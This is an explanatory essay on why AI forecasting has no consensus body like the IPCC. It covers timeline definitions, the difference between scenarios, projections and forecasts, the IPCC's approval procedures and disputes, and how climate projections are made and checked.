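# Why AI forecasting has no consensus body like the IPCC

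## What would a consensus body for AI forecasts be?

A finance ministry planning for climate change can use projections for the year 2100 that governments have agreed to treat as a shared reference. These come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which 195 governments assess climate research. Its reports describe the future climate under several possible paths of greenhouse gas emissions, a practice that Fakhruddin and Sillmann, in *The costs of shifting scenarios*, trace to the panel's first report and a scenario from 1990. The ministry has no equivalent projections for artificial intelligence (AI). Many people publish estimates of what AI will be able to do in 2035 and how it will affect growth, jobs and tax revenue, but they use different methods and definitions, and governments have not agreed to plan from any of these estimates.

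The United Kingdom's independent fiscal watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility, projects the public finances 50 years ahead. The baseline in its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) uses average productivity growth of 1.4 per cent a year until the mid-2070s. A box in the report covers how AI might affect tax receipts and workers' share of national income, but the watchdog stresses that every judgement in its analysis is its own.

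For AI, British officials have the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes five scenarios for the rest of the decade as a shared baseline for planning across government. In the mildest, "Slow Burn", progress slows and the economy gains little. In the most extreme, "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work and many people lose their jobs. The office ruled out of scope any estimate of how likely each scenario is, and all five end in 2030. An official who needs a number for 2035 has to come up with one or use one from a source with no particular standing.

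### Transformative AI, AGI and timelines

Transformative AI means AI of any kind that changes the economy or society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability instead, as AI that matches or beats people at most intellectual work. A system could meet one definition without meeting the other. If laws and habits kept an AGI out of most workplaces, it might change rather little, while a narrower system that automated a few important kinds of research might change a great deal.

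Neither term has an agreed exact definition, and a date for AGI means little without one. The Government Office for Science distinguishes three levels that AI might reach by 2030: better than people at a minority of mental tasks, level with most people at most of them, or better than experts at virtually all. A forecaster who applies the term AGI to the middle level and one who reserves it for the top could give very different dates while agreeing about everything that will happen.

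An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated level, rather than a single predicted year. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave a typical example in *AI Timelines* in 2021. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100, which leaves roughly a third for later dates and for "never". The figures predate ChatGPT and are now useful mainly for showing what a timeline looks like.

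These figures also illustrate the trouble with definitions. Karnofsky meant AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". The survey of AI researchers that Karnofsky cited alongside them asked about "human-level machine intelligence", which Karnofsky acknowledges in a footnote is different. A minority of the respondents were asked slightly reworded versions of the survey question and gave much later dates.

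### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

Researchers who study the future distinguish between scenarios, projections and forecasts, though people use the words almost interchangeably in everyday speech. Suppose a household has a £200,000 mortgage to repay over 25 years, and its fixed interest rate ends next spring. "Rates stand at 6 per cent in the spring" is a scenario, a possible course of events with no claim about how probable it is. "If rates stand at 6 per cent, we will pay about £1,290 a month" is a projection, which states what would follow if the scenario came about. "There is a one-in-five chance that we will pay more than £1,290 a month" is a forecast. It isn't conditional on a particular interest rate, so whoever makes it needs a view about where rates are going.

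People check the two kinds of statement differently. The projection is arithmetic, so it remains correct even if rates fall to 3 per cent and the household never pays close to £1,290. Whether the forecast is correct depends on how rates move, and if a forecaster makes many such statements, others can score the record.

Climate scientists also distinguish forecasts from projections. The IPCC defines a climate forecast as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve from its present state over seasons, years or about a decade. A climate projection is the simulated response of the climate to a scenario of future emissions, and that scenario rests on assumptions about society and technology "that may or may not be realized". The IPCC's *Annex I* adds in its glossary that scenarios "are neither predictions nor forecasts". It is easy to turn a projection into a forecast by accident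 because, as the IPCC's sister body for biodiversity, IPBES, points out, a projection becomes a forecast as soon as somebody calls it the most likely one.

The IPCC issues projections for 2100. Researchers have written five families of scenarios, called shared socio-economic pathways, for how population, wealth and technology might develop. They combine these with different strengths of climate policy to get a range of outcomes, from a small extra heating effect at the end of the century (1.9 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface) to a large one (8.5 watts). The finance ministry gets a projection for each path and must decide for itself which paths to prepare for.

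An AI timeline is a forecast because it states how likely something is to happen by a given year. The IPCC does not issue forecasts of this kind for the climate, so a faithful "IPCC for AI" would publish conditional statements rather than the probable date of AGI. For example, it might say that if companies keep increasing their use of computing power at the present rate, AI will be able to do certain tasks by 2035, with certain effects on output.

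Scenarios alone are much easier to produce than projections or forecasts, and the British ones show that they can be chosen without estimating their probability. For the first set, in 2023, the Government Office for Science took five uncertainties about AI and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. Its staff discarded the inconsistent ones, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative. An improbable scenario could be chosen on those grounds, since it can still be very informative. The scenarios also leave out any action by the British government, so that ministers can test their policies against them. The socio-economic pathways similarly start without climate policy.

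### Three things that people call consensus

Consensus can mean that experts hold the same view. Karnofsky used the word this way when writing that, unlike the need to act on climate change, even a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 had no robust expert consensus behind it. Karnofsky also said that no field of experts on the question existed.

A "consensus forecast" usually means an average of differing views. Such averages are often useful, but they can exist even when nobody agrees. For example, one of the studies that Karnofsky drew on worked from the cost of training an AI model as big as a human brain, and put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about 80 per cent. Another deliberately used very little information, mainly how long people had been trying to build AI and how much effort they had put in, and arrived at 20 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, which neither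 study supports, and calling it a consensus would hide how far apart the two estimates are.

Consensus can also mean a text that all parties have accepted. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) explains that each IPCC report opens with a Summary for Policymakers, which government representatives approve line by line. People who accept the same text might each have written a different one alone. The US National Academies describe a custom on expert panels in which members with the most extreme views still join in a "consensus truth" once the group has weighed the evidence. Seeking acceptance can also make a text less accurate. Pouget and colleagues mention the accusation that the IPCC has made its predictions too optimistic to reach political compromise, and they see a particular risk of such dilution where governments help to assign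 likelihoods to future scenarios.

A consensus body in the IPCC's sense produces texts that its parties accept. Parties can accept a text that reports disagreement, so disagreement among AI forecasters does not by itself rule out such a body. For example, governments could all sign a statement that experts' estimates range from 20 to 80 per cent, along with the reasons for the spread. But such disagreement would limit how useful the statement is to someone drawing up a budget.

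### Credibility, legitimacy and salience

The most influential account of what makes governments use scientific advice is *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002). It covers water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa, and fisheries in the North Atlantic. It concludes that information has to be salient, credible and legitimate at the same time. A better-known article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, followed in 2003.

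They build up the tests from a simple case in which one scientist advises one official. The scientist may answer a question the official never had, so the information must be salient, meaning that it is relevant to a decision and arrives in time for it. A farmer deciding when to plant needs to know when the rains will come, and a forecast of total rainfall is not much help. If a second scientist contradicts the first, the official must decide whom to believe. Credibility is the official's judgement that the information is scientifically sound. If there are several officials with different interests, each will also ask who took part, who chose them and whether anyone considered their own country's concerns. Legitimacy is the judgement that the process was fair.

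Failing one test can make an assessment ineffective even if it passes the other two. Cash and colleagues cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment. Its intended readers were the governments that had signed the biodiversity convention, and they largely ignored it because they had little interest in the questions it addressed. The early IPCC's organisers gave priority to credibility, through peer review and careful vetting of participants, but developing countries began to question why so few of their scientists were included.

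The tests can also conflict. If officials help choose the questions, the answers become more relevant, but outsiders may suspect that politics has biased the science. Excluding officials protects credibility but risks producing a report that nobody needs. Sometimes one step helps meet two tests, as when including more participants brings in local knowledge and makes the process look fairer.

All of this rests on case studies, none of them about AI, and the researchers do not say how much of each quality is enough, only that the threshold varies by issue and over time. They also stress that particular audiences judge all three qualities, so the US Congress and farmers in Zimbabwe may judge the same report differently. Still, other scholars have found the scheme useful well outside the field it was developed for. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, for instance,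 applies a version of it to health advice.

Each test poses a different problem for AI forecasts. Most officials cannot check a technical claim themselves, so they judge its credibility by the procedure, the people involved and, as time passes, whether the experts turned out to be right. A body whose first projection was for 2035 would have to wait until then for that last kind of evidence, which is the most convincing. On legitimacy, Pouget and colleagues observe that many countries worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about its dangers, and that a narrow focus on risk may frustrate them.

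Salience depends largely on speed. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest software tasks that leading models can complete on their own about half the time. METR's measurements, cited by the Government Office for Science, rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours by February 2026. An IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. A body that started on that schedule in March 2024 would report in 2030 or 2031.

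### The missing piece

International scientific reports on AI already exist. The first full International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025. For its successor, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Kerema and colleagues (2026) worked with representatives nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. A separate UN panel issued a preliminary report in July 2026. These reports are assessments, meaning structured expert judgements of what the published research shows, written for decision-makers. In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, the safety report states that progress to 2030 could plateau, slow, hold steady or accelerate dramatically, a range too broad to use as a numerical forecast.

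No accepted body issues dated, quantified projections of AI's capabilities and their economic effect. "Accepted" means that governments, including rival ones, have agreed to start from the body's figures even where they dislike them. "Dated" and "quantified" mean that each projection gives a year and a range, so that a treasury can use it in a model and critics can later check it. The projections have to cover the economy as well as the technology, because a finance ministry cannot forecast tax revenue from benchmark scores alone. One projection might be that, if investment in AI keeps growing at its present pace until 2030, AI will be able to do a given share of office work by 2035, and yearly productivity growth will then lie between two stated figures. The British watchdog could compare that range with its own figure of 1.4 per cent.

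## How does the IPCC win governments' agreement to its reports?

Governments accept the IPCC's reports largely because the panel belongs to them. They approve the outline of each report, nominate authors, comment on the drafts and agree the summary line by line. A government that dislikes a finding has several chances to object before the report comes out. The design was risky in 1988. According to *Origin and Design* (2022), a history of the panel's beginnings, no earlier large scientific assessment had involved policymakers so closely, and many people thought, as many still do, that science and politics should stay apart.

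### Why governments wanted a panel of their own

In October 1980 physicists, chemists, meteorologists and geographers met in Villach, Austria, to pool their knowledge of climate change. The chemical oceanographer Peter Liss, whose memories Connect4Climate (2018) published, described it as the meeting where "the scientists convinced themselves that this was serious". At another Villach meeting in 1985, the participants, who attended as individuals and not as delegates, agreed that the first half of the 21st century would bring a greater rise in global temperature than any in human history. They also urged scientists and policymakers to start examining possible responses together.

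The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Council of Scientific Unions had sponsored the workshops. In 1986 each named two experts to a new Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. This group of six had little effect, according to *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997). Bert Bolin, a member who later became the IPCC's first chair, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle". Another member found foundation money for two workshops in 1987, which produced a proposal that governments limit warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala objects that scientists had no special qualification to decide how much warming a society should tolerate, because that is a value judgement. One close observer compared the six to private consultants working for the heads of the three sponsors.

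The push for a more official assessment came from the United States, where government bodies disagreed about climate change. In 1983 the National Research Council stressed the uncertainties and advised waiting, while an Environmental Protection Agency assessment described potentially catastrophic consequences. The Department of Energy rejected the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it. UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, who had just negotiated a treaty on the ozone layer, was urging the US government to act on climate too. The American agencies compromised by recommending an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. The WMO's governing bodies took up the idea in May 1987, and the WMO and UNEP set up the IPCC in 1988.

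Governments had different reasons for wanting this. *Origin and Design* suggests that American officials wanted more control over any move from scientific findings to demands for emission cuts. The United States chaired the working group on policy responses during the first assessment, and reportedly used the position to argue that no further action was urgent. Bolin told the climate scientist Stephen Schneider in the mid-1980s that many developing countries did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part.

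Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the UN climate convention, told Agrawala that the panel's intergovernmental nature had also educated many bureaucrats about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate.

### From outline to accepted report

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. It doesn't run climate models, so the projections in its reports come from papers by research groups around the world. An AI panel that worked the same way would need a body of published projections to assess before it could issue any.

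The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and adaptation to it, and ways to cut emissions. Each writes a report, and a shorter synthesis follows. The sixth assessment, completed in 2023, involved 782 authors and 66,000 peer-reviewed articles, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions*. The physical science report from that assessment, published in August 2021, illustrates how the IPCC wins governments' agreement.

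Work begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments then approve the outline, as they did for this report in September 2017, so they help decide before the writing begins which questions the scientists will address.

Next, each government nominates experts through an official called its focal point, and observer organisations can also nominate them. The working group's bureau, a committee of experts whom governments elect for the whole cycle, selects the authors. The rules, which *Procedures* (2022) describes, require the bureau to aim for a range of scientific views, a spread of regions, a balance of men and women, and a mix of newcomers and people who have worked on earlier reports, so scientific standing is one consideration among several. *Origin and Design* adds that because states make the nominations, they may not have chosen nominees mainly on merit. The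 authors receive no pay.

Chapter authors write a first draft, which experts review. Any expert may register as a reviewer, and for the fifth assessment people declared their own expertise. The authors then write a second draft and a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, and experts and governments review both at the same time. Governments alone then send written comments on the last draft of the summary. The IPCC counted 23,462 comments on the first draft of the physical science report, 51,387 on the second and 3,158 in the final round. The whole sixth assessment received 206,478, or about 264 per author.

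Authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts. The drafts stay confidential during the review, but the IPCC publishes them with the final report, along with all the comments and replies. Anyone can then check how the authors answered an objection. The report can include recent research, because the deadline for a journal to accept a paper fell only one to three months before the authors finished the final draft.

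Each chapter also has two to four review editors, who check that the authors have dealt properly with the comments and reported genuine disputes in the field. The IPCC created this role after a row in 1996, when several American scientists, supported by an industry lobby called the Global Climate Coalition, claimed that the second assessment had broken the panel's rules and played down sceptical views. The scientists who ran the panel were trained to respond by arguing about the evidence, but they also changed the procedure, because the political stakes were too high to keep relying on the scientific community's informal habits.

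In the last step, government delegates meet with the scientists who drafted the summary and go through it sentence by sentence. Every change has to be consistent with the chapters it summarizes. Governments have to agree by consensus, not by majority vote.

The IPCC calls this line-by-line process "approval". The chapters need only "acceptance", which means governments affirm that they give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, without having discussed each line. Authors may afterwards change the substance of a chapter only to make it consistent with the approved summary, and they must list the changes. A finance ministry that uses an IPCC figure from the summary is using one that its own government has explicitly agreed to, whereas a figure that appears only in a chapter has a weaker endorsement.

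### Words with fixed meanings

Delegates who argue over whether something is "likely" need to mean the same thing by the word, so the IPCC's guidance to authors ties such words to ranges of probability. This is called calibrated language.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
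| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Authors can also use other terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95 per cent or more. Readers can use the scale to follow a judgement from one report to the next. In 2001 the panel called it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. In 2007 it used "very likely" for a similar statement. In 2013 the panel called it "extremely likely" that human influence was the dominant cause of the warming since the mid-twentieth century.

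When authors apply these words to a projection, the probability usually holds only within the scenario behind it.

Many findings can't easily be expressed as probabilities. For these, authors state their confidence on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high", based on two ratings. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they rate the agreement among studies and experts as low, medium or high. Confidence is highest when the evidence is robust and agreement is high, and lowest when the evidence is limited and agreement is low. The guidance has no formula for the cases in between, so the author team decides.

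Confidence and likelihood are easy to confuse. A person can be highly confident that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, but have very little confidence in a stranger's tip that a horse has a 90 per cent chance of winning. In a report on AI, authors could assign low confidence to a range as wide as the 20 to 80 per cent in the studies Karnofsky drew on.

### What line-by-line approval does to the text

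Katharine Mach and three colleagues tested critics' long-held suspicion that governments water the summaries down. They compared early drafts with the final text of eight summaries from the 2007 and 2014 assessments. According to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, every summary grew, by 17 to 53 per cent, and most became clearer and gained examples. Politically sensitive passages often grew even more. The text on observed temperature increases expanded by 67 per cent, and the text on an apparent pause in warming by 137 per cent.

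One notorious exception was the 2014 summary on cutting emissions. Delegates and scientists worked through the last night without finding wording that everyone could accept on international cooperation, and they cut that section by 66 per cent. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who took part and publicly criticised the outcome, partly blamed the choice of delegates. Some of them were also negotiating in the UN climate talks, so they had to approve statements on the same questions they were bargaining over.

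The study has limits. One of the researchers, Chris Field, who had co-chaired the working group behind one of the 2014 summaries, called the approval process "a little jewel". Gabriel Chan, who worked on the 2014 emissions report, thought the study matched his experience but noted that it had not examined how well the summaries represented the full reports. A summary can grow longer and clearer while leaving out the chapters' least welcome findings. Another team found the summaries harder to read than Albert Einstein's physics papers, although Mach and colleagues concluded that they were about as hard as the material required.

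Governments sometimes approve findings that some of them dislike. In 2013 the physical science authors wanted the summary to include the carbon budget, the idea that warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide ever emitted, so any temperature limit implies a limit on that total. *Changing climate change* recounts that large developing countries, including China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil, opposed the reference to cumulative emissions. One complaint was that a graph ignored greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide. The authors had expected resistance because of review comments and rumours, and had prepared the chapter text with it in mind. The delegates approved the carbon budget, reportedly as their last item.

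Two cases cannot establish a rule, but the passage that was kept described a physical relationship backed by published evidence, and the one that was mostly cut was about how countries should deal with each other. A projection that AI will be able to do certain tasks by 2035 might have the same chance of approval as the carbon budget had. A statement about which countries would gain or lose would probably have less chance.

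### The glacier error and the 2010 review

The panel's most serious crisis before the present one began in late 2009, when private emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia became public. Critics read them as proof that researchers who were also IPCC authors had hidden data. Others accused the panel's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, of a conflict of interest because the institute he directed advised companies that wanted to cut emissions. Investigators later found some of the criticisms unsubstantiated.

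But an error in the 2007 assessment came to light early in 2010. One chapter had given a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate, which was badly wrong. Governments had accepted the chapter as a whole, but the claim was not in the summary they had approved line by line. The claim had also passed expert review, and it became widely known as a mistake only after more than two years.

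The IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine its procedures. Much of the council's advice in 2010 was to make better use of existing rules. It urged review editors to use their full authority to make authors consider reviewers' comments. It called for all three working groups to describe uncertainty in the same way and for stricter handling of sources that had not been peer reviewed. It also recommended a conflict-of-interest policy and an executive committee to take decisions between the panel's sessions.

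Governments adopted many of the recommendations within about a year. In Kampala in November 2011, the IPCC (2011) raised the maximum number of review editors per chapter to four, because of their growing workload, and told the working groups to invite as wide a range of expert reviewers as possible. It let each group decide whether reviewers should be anonymous. The panel also introduced a conflict-of-interest policy. It had to weigh openness against the risk of putting off volunteers, and it keeps the forms that experts fill in confidential, which is unusual for an expert body.

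These changes made it harder to accuse the panel of acting arbitrarily, but they added work. The new protocol for handling suspected errors is so complicated that the IPCC had to draw decision trees to explain it. *Procedures* points out that IPBES, which modelled its rules on the IPCC's, has a fast-track assessment that the IPCC lacks. A body for AI forecasts would need a fast track more than the IPCC does.

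### The deadlock over the seventh assessment

Consensus also lets any government delay the work. In the first six assessment cycles, governments took between seven months and just under two years to agree on when the reports should come out, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the dispute. The seventh cycle began in July 2023 and still has no timetable for its three main reports. Governments had failed to agree on one at six sessions by October 2026, when the panel's chair, Jim Skea, suspended a week of talks in Addis Ababa.

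All four options discussed in Addis Ababa had the physical science report ready by May 2028. The last of the three reports, on cutting emissions, would follow in September or October 2028 under two of the options, in February 2029 under another and in July 2029 under the slowest. The longest delay would therefore be about ten months. This matters because the Paris Agreement's second "global stocktake", a review of the world's progress meant to guide the next national climate targets, ends in November 2028, and reports published after that would be too late to inform it.

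Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in time. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) lists Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya among the countries resisting this.

The countries that want more time mainly argue that a faster schedule would be unfair. The panel chose the authors only in August 2025, and ministries with few staff would have to review long drafts from several working groups at once. Researchers in poorer countries often find it harder to publish in journals, so a later deadline for new literature would let the IPCC consider more of their work. India told the Addis Ababa session that its position reflected "profound concerns" about the meaningful participation of developing countries' scientists, according to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume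 in December* (Bomzan, 2026), a report for a network of campaign groups sympathetic to this side. Saudi Arabia objected to a plan driven by "the political priorities of a select group". It had earlier argued that the IPCC's mandate is broader than supplying the stocktake.

Their opponents dispute most of this. The scientists who lead the working groups said the reviews overlap intentionally, so that experts can see related drafts side by side. Luxembourg's delegates argued that the sixth assessment was a poor comparison because the pandemic had delayed it, and that the plan was not rushed compared with the fifth. The least developed countries also supported the faster timetable, so it is difficult to present the slower one as the wish of developing countries in general.

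France complained of attempts to "arbitrarily slow down and postpone" the reports. Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia said that the group resisting the timetable resembled the one that had slowed or blocked talks on emission cuts. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but that some of the comments on inclusion were legitimate. A government may have too few experts to review three reports in one summer and also be glad if the report on cutting emissions misses the stocktake.

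The distrust has spread to routine business. At the March 2026 session in Bangkok, governments could not agree on the official reports of three earlier sessions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). Germany, France and others wanted the reports to make clear which country had said what. India replied that the number of countries supporting a position does not matter in a body that works by consensus.

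By the autumn the dispute had put the panel's operations at risk. Some countries objected that budget proposals favoured a particular timetable, so the Addis Ababa session ended without a budget as well. The Chilean delegate Fabrice Lambert explained that without an agreed budget the secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it already has. Governments met again online in December and, early on the 4th, agreed a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting. They postponed the timetable decision again, to a session in Singapore in March 2027. The panel announced that its work could continue, but Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the announcement "misleading" because the conditions would be very difficult, as quoted in Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7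 timeline talks* (2026).

More than 30 African countries had warned before the online meeting that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard for them to take part, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to. To keep working, the panel made a decision without many of the governments it had been created partly to involve.

Drafting has continued throughout the dispute over the timetable. Skea said in the spring that the dispute had not delayed the science, because governments had been deciding one year at a time and the rival timetables only start to diverge in 2027. Climate projections from the sixth assessment also remain usable while governments argue about the seventh. Projections of AI capabilities would go out of date much sooner, so a similar dispute in an AI panel would do more damage.

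The United States, whose agencies had proposed an intergovernmental panel, is leaving the IPCC. It pulled out of the 2025 session in Hangzhou a few days before the start, and President Donald Trump announced the withdrawal in January 2026. Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reported that by March the withdrawal had put the budget under significant pressure, when the panel was already spending more than it received. The IPCC's rules count every member of the WMO or UNEP as a member of the panel, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin still listed 195 members that month. But if American delegates stay away when governments approve the next summaries, the country that has emitted the most carbon dioxide in history will not have agreed to them.

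## How does the IPCC project the climate decades ahead?

A climate projection for 2100 begins with assumptions about population, wealth and government policy on emissions. Researchers turn these assumptions into yearly emissions of greenhouse gases, work out how strongly the gases would heat the planet, and simulate the resulting temperatures. Groups outside the IPCC do almost all of this work, and the IPCC's authors then judge how much warming the published results support.

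### From a storyline to a temperature

The storylines are called the shared socio-economic pathways. In the middle one, present trends broadly continue. In another, regions are rivals, and in a third, coal, oil and gas fuel rapid growth. Each has its own population and income projections, which researchers sometimes revise substantially. According to *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026), a 2024 update raised the middle pathway's population for 2100 by a billion, to 9.9 billion.

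Emissions also depend on climate policy, so a group of scientists under the World Climate Research Programme, the Scenario Model Intercomparison Project, chooses which combinations of storyline and policy to study. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that they can offer only a few scenarios because the largest climate models take so much computing power to run.

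Teams of energy and economics researchers then calculate the emissions with integrated assessment models, which represent the economy, the energy system and land use together. Several teams may produce their own versions of the same scenario, and the project picks one for the climate modellers. The seven scenarios in the newest set came from seven different models.

The next step is to work out the concentration of each gas in the air. Oceans, soils and plants have absorbed about 56 per cent of the carbon dioxide (CO2) that people emitted each year over the past six decades, according to the *Summary for Policymakers* of the 2021 physical science report, by Allan, Arias and colleagues. The large climate models in that report all used the same concentrations, which simpler models had calculated in advance. In the newest round, most of the large models will calculate the CO2 concentration themselves,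 so uncertainty about how much the land and oceans will absorb will widen the range of projected temperatures.

Higher concentrations of greenhouse gases trap more heat, and climate scientists call this extra heating radiative forcing. In 2019, human activity was adding 2.72 watts per square metre relative to 1750, with a range of 1.96 to 3.48. The range is wide mainly because of aerosols, tiny particles from pollution that cool the planet by an uncertain amount.

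Modelling centres around the world then simulate how the atmosphere, oceans and ice respond. They run the same scenarios so that others can compare the results, in an exercise called the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). Its sixth phase provided simulations for the 2021 report, and its seventh, CMIP7, is under way.

On average, the sixth-phase models were more sensitive to CO2 than other evidence suggested, largely because of how they simulated clouds. The IPCC had separately assessed climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2, using evidence about physical processes, recent warming and ancient climates. Its best estimate was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. For the first time in one of its reports, the IPCC combined the model results with this assessment and with a check on how well each model had reproduced past warming. The published temperature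 ranges are therefore expert judgements rather than the raw spread of model results, and models that warm too much count for less in them.

For the IPCC's sixth assessment, the work from the first emissions scenarios to the last climate simulations lasted from 2015 to 2020. By then, the first five years of each scenario had already passed. Researchers who study floods or harvests could start only after the simulations were finished.

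### Two relations that shorten the chain

Two relations let anyone estimate the result without a supercomputer. The first connects the concentration of CO2 to the extra heating:

extra heating = 3.7 × log₂(C ÷ C₀)

Here C₀ is the starting concentration, C is the new one, and the result is in watts per square metre. Each doubling adds 3.7 watts, so going from 280 to 560 parts per million has the same effect as going from 560 to 1,120, although the second step takes twice as much CO2. The concentration rose by 47 per cent between 1750 and 2019, which gives about 2.1 watts. Other gases, minus the cooling from aerosols, account for the rest of the 2.72 watts.

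The number at the end of each scenario's name is the extra heating it reaches in 2100, in watts per square metre. The middle scenario of the sixth assessment, SSP2-4.5, reaches 4.5 watts. If 3.7 watts eventually warm the planet by 3°C, then 4.5 watts would eventually warm it by about 3.6°C. The temperature in 2100 would be lower, because the oceans take centuries to warm fully.

The second relation skips concentrations and heating altogether. It is the near-proportional link behind the carbon budget that governments approved in 2013:

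warming = 0.45°C × (total CO2 in billions of tonnes ÷ 1,000)

Allan and colleagues give a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C around the central estimate of 0.45°C. Warming rises in a straight line with total emissions, even though heating rises with the logarithm of the CO2 in the air. Each extra tonne in the air traps less heat than the one before, but as emissions mount up, the land and oceans absorb a smaller share of them and the deep ocean takes up less of the heat. These effects roughly cancel out.

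People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1850 and 2019. The formula gives 1.08°C of warming for that amount, and the IPCC's best estimate of human-caused warming by the 2010s is 1.07°C. The match is partly luck, since other greenhouse gases added to the warming and aerosols offset some of it.

Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes a year, roughly the present rate, from 2020 until 2050, and then cuts emissions steadily to 20 billion by 2090. That comes to 1,200 billion tonnes in the first 30 years and another 1,200 billion in the next 40. The total of 2,400 billion tonnes would add 1.08°C to the 1.07°C of warming so far, or about 2.2°C altogether. The low and high ends of the range give 1.7°C and 2.6°C.

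This path is close to SSP2-4.5, in which emissions stay near their current level until the middle of the century. The IPCC's very likely range for that scenario is 2.1 to 3.5°C above the late nineteenth century, averaged over 2081–2100. The formula's estimate falls just inside the bottom of that range because it counts only future changes in CO2. In all five of the panel's scenarios, changes in methane, aerosols and the gases that form ozone add some warming. Cleaner air, for example, has fewer particles to reflect sunlight.

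### Leaving the choice of path open

Allan and colleagues state that the "feasibility or likelihood of individual scenarios" is outside the assessment. A government that exports oil and one that is losing land to the sea can therefore both approve the sentence that gives 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming for the middle scenario, without accepting that the world is following that scenario or should depart from it. A single forecast of the temperature in 2100 would require forecasting climate policy, including the policies of the governments that approve the report.

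Van Vuuren and colleagues cite three attempts to assign probabilities to emissions and call them valuable, but decline to do the same for the new scenarios because the necessary judgements "are not widely shared across the community". They require only that each scenario be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is more than negligible, and they admit that plausibility is also subjective.

In the 2021 report, the very likely range of warming for 2081–2100 was 1.0 to 1.8°C on the lowest emissions path and 3.3 to 5.7°C on the highest. An engineer designing a sea wall gets no help from the report in choosing between them.

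### How well past projections did

Nobody can check a projection for 2100 yet, but researchers can compare projections made decades ago with the warming that followed. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues did this for 17 projections, the oldest from 1970 and the newest from the IPCC's 2001 report. They compared each projected trend with observed temperatures from the year of publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. They counted the two as consistent if the difference between them could plausibly be zero.

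Ten of the 17 projections passed. Four projected too much warming and three too little. But about half of the projections had assumed extra heating that differed significantly from what occurred, so the researchers ran a second test. They divided each projection's warming by its assumed heating, divided the observed warming by the actual heating, and compared the two ratios. Fourteen of the 17 passed this test.

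The best-known case is the projection NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988. His middle scenario, which he called the most plausible of three, overshot the later warming by about 54 per cent. It assumed that the heating driving the warming would grow 27 per cent faster than it did, mainly because Hansen's team expected more methane and halocarbons, industrial gases that include CFCs. After correcting for this, the projected warming was still about a fifth too high, which is within the uncertainty.

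The correction matters because comparing projected and observed temperatures alone does not separate errors about how the climate responds from errors about what people would emit. Only errors about the climate's response are a reason to distrust the physics. Climate modellers had no special knowledge of how fast industry would grow or which gases governments would restrict.

The correction can also show that a projection was right by luck. Several models from the 1970s were too sensitive because they ignored the time that the oceans take to warm. They also left out every gas except CO2. These errors offset each other, so the projected temperatures came out about right. One of these projections, from 1970, matched the observed temperatures but failed the test once the correction was applied.

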